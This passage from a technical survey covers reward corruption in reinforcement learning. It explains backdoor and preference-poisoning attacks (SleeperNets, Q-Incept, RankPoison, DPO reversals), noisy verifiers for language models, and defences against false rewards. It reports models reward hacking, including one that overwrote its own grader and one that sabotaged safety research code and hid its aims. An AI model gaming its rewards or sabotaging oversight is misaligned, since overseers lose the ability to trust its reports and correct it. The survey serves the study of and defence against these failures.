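A reward of ±c works in Atari games partly because one wrong move often matters little. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove that it can fail elsewhere, however large c is. For example, the target action might end the episode in the current state but be harmless in all later ones, with the trigger always present. An agent that obeys now receives c, while one that disobeys loses c but can then collect c at every later step. At γ = 0.9, these later bonuses are worth 9c, so disobeying is better, with a net value of 8c. Raising c doesn't help because it scales both totals equally.

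Fixed rewards can also harm normal behaviour. An agent that has learned to obey the trigger earns a bonus whenever the trigger appears, and a longer route gives the trigger more chances to appear. The bonuses then make slow episodes attractive, as a positive offset does.

The SleeperNets attack solves both problems by making the false reward depend on the agent's future return. In a marked state, the agent receives

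1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

where a⁺ is the target action and the first term is 1 if the agent takes it and 0 otherwise. The second term cancels everything the agent can expect to earn afterwards. If the attacker marks s1 in the chain and wants the agent to stop, going earns −0.81 now and 0.81 later, which makes 0, while stopping is worth 1.

The marked s1 now has a value of 1 instead of 0.81, which would also raise the value of s0, the state before it. The attacker prevents this by lowering the reward for the move into the marked state by 0.9 × 0.19 = 0.171, which keeps the value of s0 at 0.729.

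Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy for the resulting false task always takes the target action in marked states and is optimal for the true task everywhere else. The proof assumes that marked states never occur naturally, and it guarantees the backdoor only if the learner finds the best policy, which PPO may not do. The attacker doesn't know the true values, so it adapts the attack by waiting until the episode ends and estimating them from the rewards that followed.

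The experiments used PPO on six tasks, including driving, a robotic car, Bitcoin trading and two Atari games. The attacker could mark between 0.005% and 0.5% of the steps. At the best setting for each task, the agents took the target action 100% of the time when they saw the trigger and earned at least 96.5% of the normal return. A version of TrojDRL that left actions unchanged succeeded 57% of the time on a highway-merging task and 73% in a car race, but over 98% on the two Atari games.

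The choice of settings mattered on the harder tasks. In the car race, the SleeperNets attack succeeded as little as 22% of the time with other settings. On the robotic car, the normal return averaged 96.5% with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, so the true loss could be larger than the average suggests.

The false rewards could be very large. On the highway task, one setting used c = 40, although agents in a later study by the same group earned only about 15 in a whole episode. With that setting, the attack succeeded almost completely without the −γV(s′) term, so part of the advantage over TrojDRL on this task came from other features, such as choosing the changes after the episode ended.

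### Backdoors with rewards in the normal range

Clipping a learner's rewards removes the large values that SleeperNets relies on. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, use a small example to show that false rewards alone then cannot always plant a backdoor. In their example, the target action ends the episode, while the other action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and is therefore worth 9 at γ = 0.9. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the attacker can make the target action worth at most 1.

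Their new attack, Q-Incept, gets around this by rewriting the recorded actions. It looks for recorded steps where the agent did unusually well, adds the trigger to the observation and replaces the action with the target action. The learner then credits the target action with a good outcome that a different action produced.

The table shows how often PPO agents took the target action when they saw the trigger. All three attacks had to keep their rewards within the range seen so far in training.

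| Task | Share of steps marked | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| CAGE-2 (network defence) | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Highway merging | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Robotic car | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |

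On the highway task, SleeperNets fell from 100% to 1.5% even though the attacker could mark 20 times as many steps as in the earlier study. Breakout was easy for all three attacks, probably because the player can often stand still for several steps without harm. Normal returns were similar under the three attacks on most tasks. On Pacman, agents under Q-Incept averaged 583 points, compared with 666 and 671 under the other two attacks, but individual runs differed widely.

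Rathbun and colleagues also ran Q-Incept on CAGE-2 without replacing any actions, and its success rate fell below 5%. Most of its success on that task therefore comes from replacing actions. For an attacker who can alter only observations and rewards, a narrow reward range is a serious obstacle when the target action has consequences that are bad for the agent.

### A backdoor planted through rewards alone

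Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in RL*, choose a trigger that the agent meets on its own during training, so the attacker doesn't need to mark observations at that stage. In CartPole, the trigger is a cart more than 0.5 units to the right of the centre. For the simulated robots Hopper and Walker2d, it is an unusual head angle. After training, the attacker activates the backdoor by setting the observed position or angle to a trigger value.

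The target policy copies a normal policy that the attacker trained beforehand, except in trigger states, where it takes a harmful action. To find the smallest reward changes that make this policy optimal, the attacker solves almost the same problem as Ma and colleagues, but with two neural networks in place of tables. One network learns the reward change for each state and action, and the other learns the Q-values the attacker wants. Both learn from transitions in the agent's buffer, so the attacker needs no model of the environment.

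The attack adds a perturbation to every reward the agent collects, so C/T is 100%. The table shows the average returns over five runs. The margin ε was 0.25 for the robots and 4 for CartPole.

| Task and learner | Clean agent, no trigger | Attacked agent, no trigger | Clean agent, trigger | Attacked agent, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, DQN | 471 | 468 | 464 | 136 |
| Hopper, PPO | 3,486 | 3,251 | 3,449 | 517 |
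| Walker2d, PPO | 3,541 | 3,378 | 3,350 | 962 |

The paper measures success by this loss of return, which was 71% on CartPole and Walker2d and 85% on Hopper. The attack was harder to hide at other settings, where the normal return fell by up to 23% on Hopper and 26% on Walker2d. One reason could be that the trigger occurs naturally, so the agent activates its own backdoor.

On CartPole, Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared the attack with simpler schemes, including a fixed penalty for non-target actions in trigger states. By their measure of the size of reward changes, the new attack required 59% less change than the fixed penalty in trigger states, but only 10% less over the whole state space. It spreads small changes over many ordinary states, so it is harder to detect by looking for large rewards, but it leaves traces in almost every state. With the trigger present, the agent's return was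 16 or less under all four attacks. It was 8 under the new attack, far below the 136 in the table, so the strength of the backdoor on this task is uncertain.

### Why the average return hides a backdoor

A training curve averages over thousands of steps, few of which involve the trigger. In TrojDRL's targeted attacks, one frame in 4,000 contained the trigger, and these frames were evenly spaced. It took about 25 consecutive frames with the trigger to make a Breakout agent lose a life, so an isolated one did very little harm.

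SleeperNets and Q-Incept leave even fewer visible signs. They edit the records after each episode, so during training the agent acts only on clean observations and never carries out the harmful behaviour. Tests of the finished agent also miss the attack if they don't include the trigger, because they measure only the behaviour that the attacker wanted to preserve.

Individual rewards can still reveal the attack. On Q*bert, where normal rewards lie between 0 and 1, the unrestricted versions of SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced values from −5 to +6. The average reward barely changes, but an engineer who plotted the highest and lowest rewards would notice these values immediately. Q-Incept stays within the normal range, so the same plot would show nothing unusual.

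The online untargeted experiments measure an attack's success by the true reward of the best policy. By that measure, a perfect backdoor would count as a failed attack. The online attack by Xu and Singh steers an agent to a chosen policy, but the agent follows that policy all the time. A backdoor also lets the attacker choose when the harmful behaviour appears.

### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

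An agent may keep learning from true rewards after the attacker has left. If the agent stores its values in a table, this would never remove the backdoor when the trigger does not occur naturally, because the marked s1 has its own values, which only marked data can correct. In a neural network, clean updates also change the weights that the backdoor uses, so the backdoor may fade, but the update rule alone does not determine whether or how fast it fades.

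The SleeperNets experiments offer indirect evidence. The attacker stopped marking steps whenever the attack's success rate reached 100% and resumed when it fell. On Breakout, the attacker marked only 0.001% of all steps, although the budget allowed 0.03%. The backdoor therefore needed little upkeep while the agent went on learning from mostly clean data. But the attacker could still repair the backdoor, so the experiment does not show how long it would last without repair.

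Deliberate retraining also has problems. Kiourti and colleagues point out that an agent that returns to the environment for new data may encounter the trigger again. The alternative is to retrain on stored inputs, as one would with an image classifier, but those inputs are not labelled with the correct actions. Kiourti and colleagues did not test either approach.

Clean training is more likely to work against a trigger that occurs naturally, like those of Zhang, Lu and colleagues, because the agent sometimes receives true rewards in the trigger states. However, these researchers chose states that a normal agent rarely visits, so such corrections would be infrequent.

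## Language models: faulty graders, poisoned preferences and self-made reward errors

In a control task, the simulator computes the true reward, and the attacker then changes it. No simulator can compute the true quality of a language model's answer, so developers use a substitute measure. Errors in that measure corrupt the reward even when nobody attacks the training.

Two substitutes are common. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The language model then trains on the reward model's scores, traditionally with PPO. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with an answer key or running code against tests. An answer earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails, so a false pass perturbs the reward by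 +1 and a false fail by −1.

### One false pass among eight answers

RLVR usually relies on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO without a critic. As *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, GRPO compares several answers to the same question instead. The model writes G answers, and the advantage of answer i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and the standard deviation cover the G rewards of that group. Every word of the answer receives this advantage, and PPO's clipping rule limits the update. The table gives the advantages for eight answers, with and without the division by the standard deviation.

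| Answers that pass | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a fail | Pass, no division | Fail, no division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 1.29 | −0.77 | 0.625 | −0.375 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 | −0.875 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

If all eight answers are wrong and the checker makes no mistake, every advantage is 0 and there is no update. With one false pass, that wrong answer receives 2.65, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight, and the other seven receive −0.38. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation, which divides by seven instead of eight, give 2.47.)

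Correct answers in the group reduce the effect of a false pass. If two of eight answers are correct, they receive 1.73 each, and the six wrong ones receive −0.58 each. If one of the six passes by mistake, all three passing answers receive 1.29, which is half of what the wrong answer would have received if it were the only one to pass. A false pass therefore has the strongest effect on questions that the model cannot yet solve.

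False fails have the opposite pattern. If the grader wrongly fails one of eight correct answers, that answer receives an advantage of −2.65. If it fails the only correct answer in a group, the model learns nothing from the question.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on errors in automatic checkers, describes a variant called Dr. GRPO that leaves out the division. A lone false pass then receives an advantage of 0.875, which is still the largest, but its group counts for less in training. The total positive advantage in a group with one pass is 66% of that in a group where half the answers pass with the division, and 44% without it. Leaving out the division reduces the weight of a lone true success just as much, so the model also learns more slowly from its first correct answers to hard questions.

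### Checkers that make random mistakes

Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that pass and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that fail. If the mistakes are otherwise random, a correct answer earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses default rates of 10% false passes and 20% false fails, which give a J of 0.7. Correct answers still earn more on average, so learning goes in the right direction but more slowly. At J = 0 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below 0 wrong answers earn more.

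Gupta and Joshi collect results that mostly agree with this. The first experiment in the table, by Lv and colleagues, used PPO and reversed the rewards for whole questions. The second, from *Rate or Fate?* (2026), used GRPO with eight answers per question and averaged the results of five runs.

| Model and test | Error in the reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 (500 competition problems) | None | 75.9% |
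| Same | Reversed on 40% of questions | 72.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Python programming | None | 20.8% |
| Same | J = 0.3, mostly false fails | 16.0% |
| Same | J = 0.3, mostly false passes | 14.6% |

The Qwen2.5-7B model started at 4.8%, so it gained almost as much as it would have from true rewards, even though J was only 0.2. Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant. It collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed 30% of the rewards, although, based on J alone, learning should only have slowed.

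False passes did more harm than false fails at the same J. One possible reason is the division by the standard deviation. Suppose that 20% of answers are correct. With 60% false passes and 10% false fails, 66% of answers pass, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.47. If the two error rates are swapped, only 16% pass, and the standard deviation is 0.37. J is 0.3 in both cases, but dividing by the smaller standard deviation makes the average difference in scaled reward between correct and wrong answers about 29% larger.

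How errors are distributed within groups also matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. With eight answers per group, individual errors at a 10% rate would affect 57% of groups and would create updates in groups where all answers deserve the same reward. Reversing all the rewards in such a group leaves them equal, so the advantages remain 0.

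Random errors can also permanently reduce performance. In tests that Gupta and Joshi describe, these errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The runs had a fixed length, used no clipping and penalized moving away from the starting model. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the training set-up probably caused part of the drop.

### Wrong answer keys

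A wrong entry in the answer key rewards the same wrong answer every time, so the error is not random in the same way. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies answer keys made from a model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per question.

They began with a dataset from earlier work in which every label was supposed to be wrong, but 8 labels in a random sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and the original checker had failed to recognise some correct answers written in a different notation. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, a symbolic checker and a second language model, they removed 16.4% of the data and kept 12,769 problems with wrong labels.

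A model trained on these labels scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. The average drop across five tests grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 points with 100%. The model still solved more problems on its first attempt than before training, but its score with several attempts fell by up to 6.1 points.

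The model could easily produce the wrong labels because they came from its own mistakes. Its average reward was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on the clean ones, and its answers became less varied. Someone looking only at the training curve would therefore think the corrupted run was going better.

Using random integers as labels did even more damage, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below its starting level. Answers rarely match a random integer, but when one of 16 answers does, it receives an advantage of 3.87 even though it is almost always wrong.

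Zhu and Kang also tested the effect of human annotation errors in BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. They corrected 62% of a sample of 600 examples. Five models scored 5% to 12% lower when trained on the uncorrected sample than on the corrected one. This test is better evidence about ordinary annotation errors than the tests with artificial labels, though the sample was small.

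### Why random rewards raised a maths score

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that a Qwen model improved greatly even when its rewards contained no information about correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% accuracy on MATH-500, with GRPO for 300 steps. True rewards raised its accuracy by 29.1 points, wrong labels by 24.1, rewards assigned by coin flip by 21.4, and rewards for putting any answer in the required box by 13.8.

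Llama and OLMo models gained little from such rewards or got worse, which suggests that the Qwen model already had a useful habit that training could strengthen. Shao and colleagues identified writing Python code as one candidate. Qwen2.5-Math-7B did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those answers and in 28.0% of the others. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to 95.6%. Making the model begin with a sentence about using Python raised its score by 15.0 points without training, while the same sentence lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points.

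Random rewards should not favour answers that use code, because these and other answers receive the same advantage on average. Shao and colleagues attribute the shift towards code to PPO-style clipping, which limits how far an update can raise a word's probability. With a limit of 20%, rare words soon reach it, but a word with a probability of 0.9 would have to pass an impossible 1.08 before clipping stopped its rise. Random updates can therefore strengthen the model's existing tendencies instead of cancelling out.

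Shao and colleagues tested the effect of clipping by turning it off and, separately, by changing the batch sizes so that the policy was updated only once per batch and the clipping limit never applied. The robust gain disappeared in both cases, although individual runs without clipping sometimes improved by chance.

Chen, Li and colleagues dispute the explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025). They derive a bound on the effect of clipping and argue that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes the model's answers less varied, which does not by itself make them better. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. QwQ comes from the same developer as Qwen, so Llama is the more independent case.

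Another objection is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had probably seen many of the MATH-500 test problems before. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the model the first 60% of each problem, and it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Neither model did this for any problem in LiveMathBench, a newer test. When Wu and colleagues trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. Random rewards made training unstable, and reversed rewards quickly damaged the model's ability to calculate.

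Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025 fit this objection. Those problems were newer than the models' training data, and rewards other than the true one changed accuracy by only −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The starting score may also have been too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it, so part of the apparent learning was adaptation to the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also criticise the starting scores in *Spurious Rewards* and similar papers, which they compared with official and standardised results.

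The "incorrect" labels that Zhu and Kang found to be partly correct also came from this study. Their finding helps to explain the gain from those labels, but not the gain from coin flips, which use no labels.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines how the starting model and the prompt affect training. When two versions of a model trained on identical answers and random rewards, one changed more than the other. In another test, an OLMo-2 model received prompts of random tokens (words or parts of words), and the outcome differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came first. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. A good score after training on unreliable rewards is therefore weak evidence that the rewards were harmless, because the model may have improved for reasons unrelated to them.

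### Flipped preferences and reward models

An attacker can also manipulate rewards by tampering with the human comparisons that the reward model learns from. Reversing a few recorded choices can corrupt every reward the model later produces, so the attacker does not need to change any rewards during training.

Randomly reversing people's choices mostly weakens the preference a reward model learns. These models usually score answers so that the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that people prefer the first answer to the second. If people choose answer A over B 90% of the time, the difference is 2.20. Reversing a random 10% of the choices lowers A's share to 82% and the difference to 1.52, but A still scores higher. An attacker has more effect by reversing choices in comparisons that share a feature.

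RankPoison (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), an early attack, reversed selected comparisons so that the longer answer won, and the language model learned to write longer answers. The attack also filtered the candidate comparisons to limit damage to the model's safety training. A second version planted a backdoor, as in the control tasks, so that a trigger in the question led to a longer answer.

RankPoison works through the reward model, which scores new answers during reinforcement learning. If the reward model has learned to favour length, it may give an unusually long answer a higher score than any answer in the original dataset. The policy can then learn to produce such answers, even though nobody compared them.

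Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. If people preferred answer a to answer a′ for prompt s, the loss is

−log σ( β [ log(π(a | s)/μ(a | s)) − log(π(a′ | s)/μ(a′ | s)) ] )

Here μ is a fixed reference model, β sets the strength of the comparison, and σ turns a number into a probability. Training on this loss makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

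Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, analyse DPO for models whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of each answer, apart from a normalising term. They show that reversing one comparison changes the gradient by the same vector at every point in training. Suppose the model currently gives probability u to the recorded preference for answer a over answer a′. The true comparison pushes the model towards a with strength β(1 − u), and the reversed one pushes it towards a′ with strength βu. Because these pushes are in opposite directions, the total change is the sum of their strengths, which is always β, multiplied by the difference between the two answers' features. For example, if u is 0.9, a push of 0.1β towards a becomes a push of 0.9β towards a′.

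The attacker can therefore calculate the effect of every reversal before training starts. To impose a target policy, the attacker must find a set of reversals whose vectors cancel the gradient g† that the clean data would produce at that policy. Each reversal adds a vector of length at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least ‖g†‖/(2β) reversals. If g† has length 20 and β is 0.1, the minimum is 100.

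An attack that meets this minimum can still fail, because the attacker can reverse only existing comparisons and there may be no combination of them that produces the required vector. Deciding whether such a combination exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently. Yang and colleagues proposed two methods for choosing the reversals and tested them on artificial data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset. One method was very sensitive to a penalty setting, and the other worked much better when the comparisons' feature differences were less alike.

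Reversing a preference also has a constant effect when the reward model is linear in its features. In a full language model, the effect depends on the current weights, so the attacker cannot calculate it just once. DPO trains on a fixed dataset, as offline reinforcement learning does, so unlike in RLHF, the poisoned model does not collect new false rewards for the answers it learns to give.

### Why a policy reinforces its own errors

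A policy can learn to exploit grading mistakes that follow a pattern. This exploitation is reward tampering in the broad sense, because the agent's own answers cause the false rewards. The policy cannot learn to make random mistakes more frequent, because they do not depend on what the answer contains.

Suppose that answers with a certain phrase always pass, whether or not they are correct, and that other answers pass with probability c. Let q be the share of answers that contain the phrase. The REINFORCE calculation for the chain then gives an average change in the log-odds of q proportional to

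q(1 − q)(1 − c)

With c = 0.5, the push towards the phrase is 25 times stronger at q = 50% than at q = 1%. On-policy learning therefore amplifies the error. Each update makes the phrase more common, so the next batch contains more false passes, which produce a stronger update. An off-policy learner would still have older answers in its buffer to dilute the false passes, but PPO and GRPO discard older answers.

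The checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to this danger. If only 1% of wrong answers contain the phrase at first, and no correct answer fails, J is 0.99. Once every answer contains the phrase, every wrong answer passes and J is 0. GRPO can't then correct the policy, because all eight answers in each group receive the same reward and every advantage is 0. Only something outside the reward, such as a penalty for moving away from the starting model, can still change the policy.

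According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues tested such triggers on arithmetic tasks. The loss in accuracy depended on how often the model used the trigger at the start and how much it gained from doing so, as the formula suggests. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under true rewards. With the opening word "Certainly" as the trigger, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

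Shao and colleagues also rewarded answers for containing "python", but this improved Qwen2.5-Math's performance on MATH-500. After 20 training steps, the word appeared in more than 99% of its answers. The model's answers tended to be good when it wrote Python, so the false reward happened to strengthen a useful habit. The same reward can improve or harm performance, depending on what else the model does when it earns the reward.

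Language models used as judges have such weaknesses even when nobody plants them. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run in which 94% of the outputs became "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted answers that merely opened like reasoning. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge approved. The empty answers became entrenched within about 170 steps.

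A learned reward can fail more gradually. In one experiment, a policy was trained with GRPO on a reward model that scores individual reasoning steps. When the experimenters rephrased the policy's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, because much of what it had learned was a style that the reward model scored highly.

Some methods let the model generate its own labels by treating the most common answer in a group as correct. At the start of one such run, only 37% of these labels were right, but 92% of the rewards were still correct because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority and so rarely earned a reward. This protection disappears as the answers become more alike. In another run that Gupta and Joshi report, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the average reward kept rising.

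### Corrupt reward channels and real training environments

Everitt and colleagues had already analysed such errors in 2017, with their example of the robot in the shower. Gupta and Joshi cite their finding that a few corrupt states can lead to nearly the worst possible loss. If 1 state in 1,000 has a false reward of 1 and all the others have rewards of at most 0.9, an agent that can stay in the corrupt state will do so. The accurate rewards in the other 999 states do not help, because the agent chooses where to go.

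In programming tasks, the reward often comes from files that the model may be able to change. Gupta and Joshi let Phi-4-mini, a small language model, overwrite its own grader during training. Its first attempts failed and it went back to ordinary solutions, but later attempts succeeded. By the end, it cheated in 99.9% of its answers and solved 1.2% of the problems. The model was most likely to return to cheating late in training when rewards for honest solutions were scarce. The GRPO table suggests why, since one successful cheat receives an advantage of 2.65 if the seven other answers fail.

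Earlier training can make it easier for a model to discover how to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models to imitate recorded solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, began to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the imitation training, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their true performance stopped improving but did not collapse.

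Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming environments that they knew to be vulnerable. The environments came from Anthropic's actual training programme (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). One trick was to end the test program early with an exit code that the grader counted as success.

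The model learned to cheat, and it also behaved worse on tasks unrelated to the faulty graders. When the experimenters asked it to work on code for research into such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. In half of its answers to simple questions about its goals, its private reasoning described hiding its real aims. Because a language model uses the same weights for all its tasks, rewarding one kind of cheating can change its general behaviour.

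The environments were real, but the experimenters chose vulnerable ones and gave the model knowledge of the tricks. The study shows what can happen in production environments but does not measure how often ordinary training runs go wrong. Evidence from other models is mostly smaller in scale. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few of the trained models had more than 32 billion parameters.

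Reports of cheating in evaluations are a different kind of evidence, because an evaluation does not update the model. In one set of tests with 13 frontier models, between 0% and 22.3% of attempts at tool-using tasks exploited the grading script. In another, an automated attacker was run on tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and for 28.5% of them it found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. These results show that the graders have exploitable faults, but the faults would corrupt rewards during training only if developers used the same graders to reward a model. Gupta and Joshi found no study that had yet trained models on such long, multi-step tasks while measuring the graders' errors.

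## Trials of defences

An agent cannot tell from a single reward whether it is false. In *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, Wang, Liu and Li (2018) cite a proof by Everitt and colleagues that unrestricted corruption can mislead any agent. Every defence therefore assumes something about the attack, such as that the errors are random or affect few episodes, and can fail against attacks that break this assumption.

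### Correcting the reward before the learner uses it

Wang and colleagues assume that rewards are misreported at random. Suppose there are two true levels, r₊ and r₋. Let e₊ be the share of r₊ rewards that arrive as r₋, and e₋ the share of r₋ rewards that arrive as r₊. The learner replaces each reported reward with a *surrogate reward*:

r̂ = [(1 − e₋) r₊ − e₊ r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋) if the report is r₊

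r̂ = [(1 − e₊) r₋ − e₋ r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋) if the report is r₋

If the true reward is either 1 or 0, a 1 is misreported as 0 with probability e₊ = 20%, and a 0 is misreported as 1 with probability e₋ = 10%, the correction replaces a reported 1 with 1.286 and a reported 0 with −0.143. When the true reward is 1, the learner receives 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1 on average. When it is 0, the average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. The correction therefore removes the bias, and Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with these surrogate rewards converges to the correct values.

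The correction makes the rewards noisier. It divides by J, the same quantity that describes noisy checkers for language models, and the bound on the number of samples needed grows with 1/J². Compared with J = 1, the bound is about twice as large at J = 0.7 and 25 times as large at J = 0.2.

If the error rates are unknown, the learner estimates them by majority vote. For each state and action, it takes the most frequently reported reward as the true one and counts the others as errors. This works only if the true reward for a given state and action never varies. For example, if one action gives a true reward of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 otherwise, and all other actions give 0, the learner counts the first action's true zeros as errors and values that action at 1 instead of 0.8. On clean data, the method therefore does little harm when rewards are deterministic but can overvalue actions whose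 rewards vary randomly.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on CartPole, where the true reward for every step is +1, and noise changed some of these rewards to −1. The table shows the average score out of 200 with and without the correction, which used estimated error rates.

| Rewards reversed | Q-learning | DQN | Dueling DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 170 → 182 | 187 → 200 | 188 → 186 |
| 30% | 135 → 161 | 173 → 187 | 169 → 200 |
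| 70% | 57 → 172 | 17 → 189 | 12 → 191 |

At 30%, the average reward per step is still +0.4, so the best policy is to keep the pole up. At 70%, the average is −0.4, and an uncorrected agent does best by dropping the pole quickly. Averaging successive rewards without correcting them left DQN at 15.6 at the 70% rate, because averaging removes noise but not bias.

The estimated rates succeed at 70%, which is puzzling because a majority vote cannot distinguish a true +1 that is misreported 70% of the time from a true −1 that is reported correctly 70% of the time. The good scores probably depend on something beyond the vote, such as a detail of the implementation.

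PPO's results on Atari games were more mixed. These scores again compare no correction with a correction based on estimated rates.

| Game | 10% noise | 30% noise | 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 1,835 → 2,844 | 538 → 1,543 | 495 → 1,618 |
| Carnival | 1,239 → 5,515 | 920 → 4,094 | 380 → 4,529 |
| Phoenix | 4,609 → 5,669 | 2,600 → 2,589 | 127 → 2,792 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1,709 → 2,295 | 1,110 → 1,591 | 492 → 1,917 |
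| Seaquest | 849 → 2,334 | 409 → 262 | 0 → 329 |

The paper reports an average improvement of 80.8% at 30% noise. That figure compares summed raw scores, and Carnival alone accounts for 70% of the increase. When the error rates were known, scores improved on all five games at this noise level, so the fall on Seaquest may come from poor estimates of those rates.

None of these tests resembles a targeted attack. If an attacker lowers the final reward in the chain to 0.7 every time, the majority vote returns 0.7, the estimated error rate is zero, and the learner corrects nothing. The inducing attack of Xu and colleagues would also go uncorrected, because it always alters the reward for a given action in a given state in the same way. Wang and colleagues changed the error rates three times during training on a small task, and the estimates tracked the changes. But those changes followed a fixed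 schedule and did not depend on what the agent had learned.

### Learning a model of the reward

Majority voting needs many reports for the same state and action, which are rare in large tasks. Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024), in *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, use a neural network instead. They divide the reward range into intervals and train the network to predict the probability that the observed reward falls in each interval, given the state, action and next state. The learner then shifts the observed reward into the most likely interval. The general version of the method also estimates the reward range and the number of intervals.

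This method tolerates frequent errors if they are scattered across intervals. If there are six intervals and 70% of rewards are misreported, spread evenly over the five false intervals, the true interval still receives 30% of the reports and each false one receives 14%. An attacker who moves 51% of the reports for one transition into the same false interval would defeat the method.

The main tests added random errors to PPO's rewards on four simulated robot tasks. The general version scored within 5% of the best result in 44 of 48 settings. The best earlier method did so in about a dozen.

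On clean rewards, the defence scored 4% below plain PPO on Walker2d, 3% above it on HalfCheetah and 30% above it on Hopper. These runs had no reward errors to remove, but Chen and colleagues note that mild reward noise seems to help PPO explore on Hopper, so errors in the learned reward may have had a similar effect. When random values between −1 and 1 replaced some of the rewards on HalfCheetah, the defence did worse than plain PPO, scoring 2,332 compared with 2,779.

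More generally, the first signs of a better policy are hard to tell from false rewards because both look unusual. Good rewards are rare early in HalfCheetah training, and a network trained with an ordinary classification loss tended to assign them to the most common interval. The average score was 852 with that loss and 2,127 with one that gives more weight to mistakes further from the correct interval. Estimating the reward range from all past rewards, instead of those from the last 20 rounds of training, also cut the score on clean rewards from 2,698 to 1,668.

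Both kinds of correction act before the update, so they can protect the critic and the policy in any of the algorithm families. With off-policy learners, however, early estimation errors stay in the replay buffer if the program stores corrected rewards there. Storing the observed rewards and correcting them when the learner samples them would avoid this.

### Filtering policy-gradient updates

A policy-gradient learner averages over many samples, so one very large false return can dominate an update. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) address this in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* with Filtered Policy Gradient (FPG), which removes outlying samples from the update. The attacker they consider knows the task and the algorithm, watches the whole training run and can replace any reward or next state. Its only limit is that it can corrupt at most a fraction ε of the episodes.

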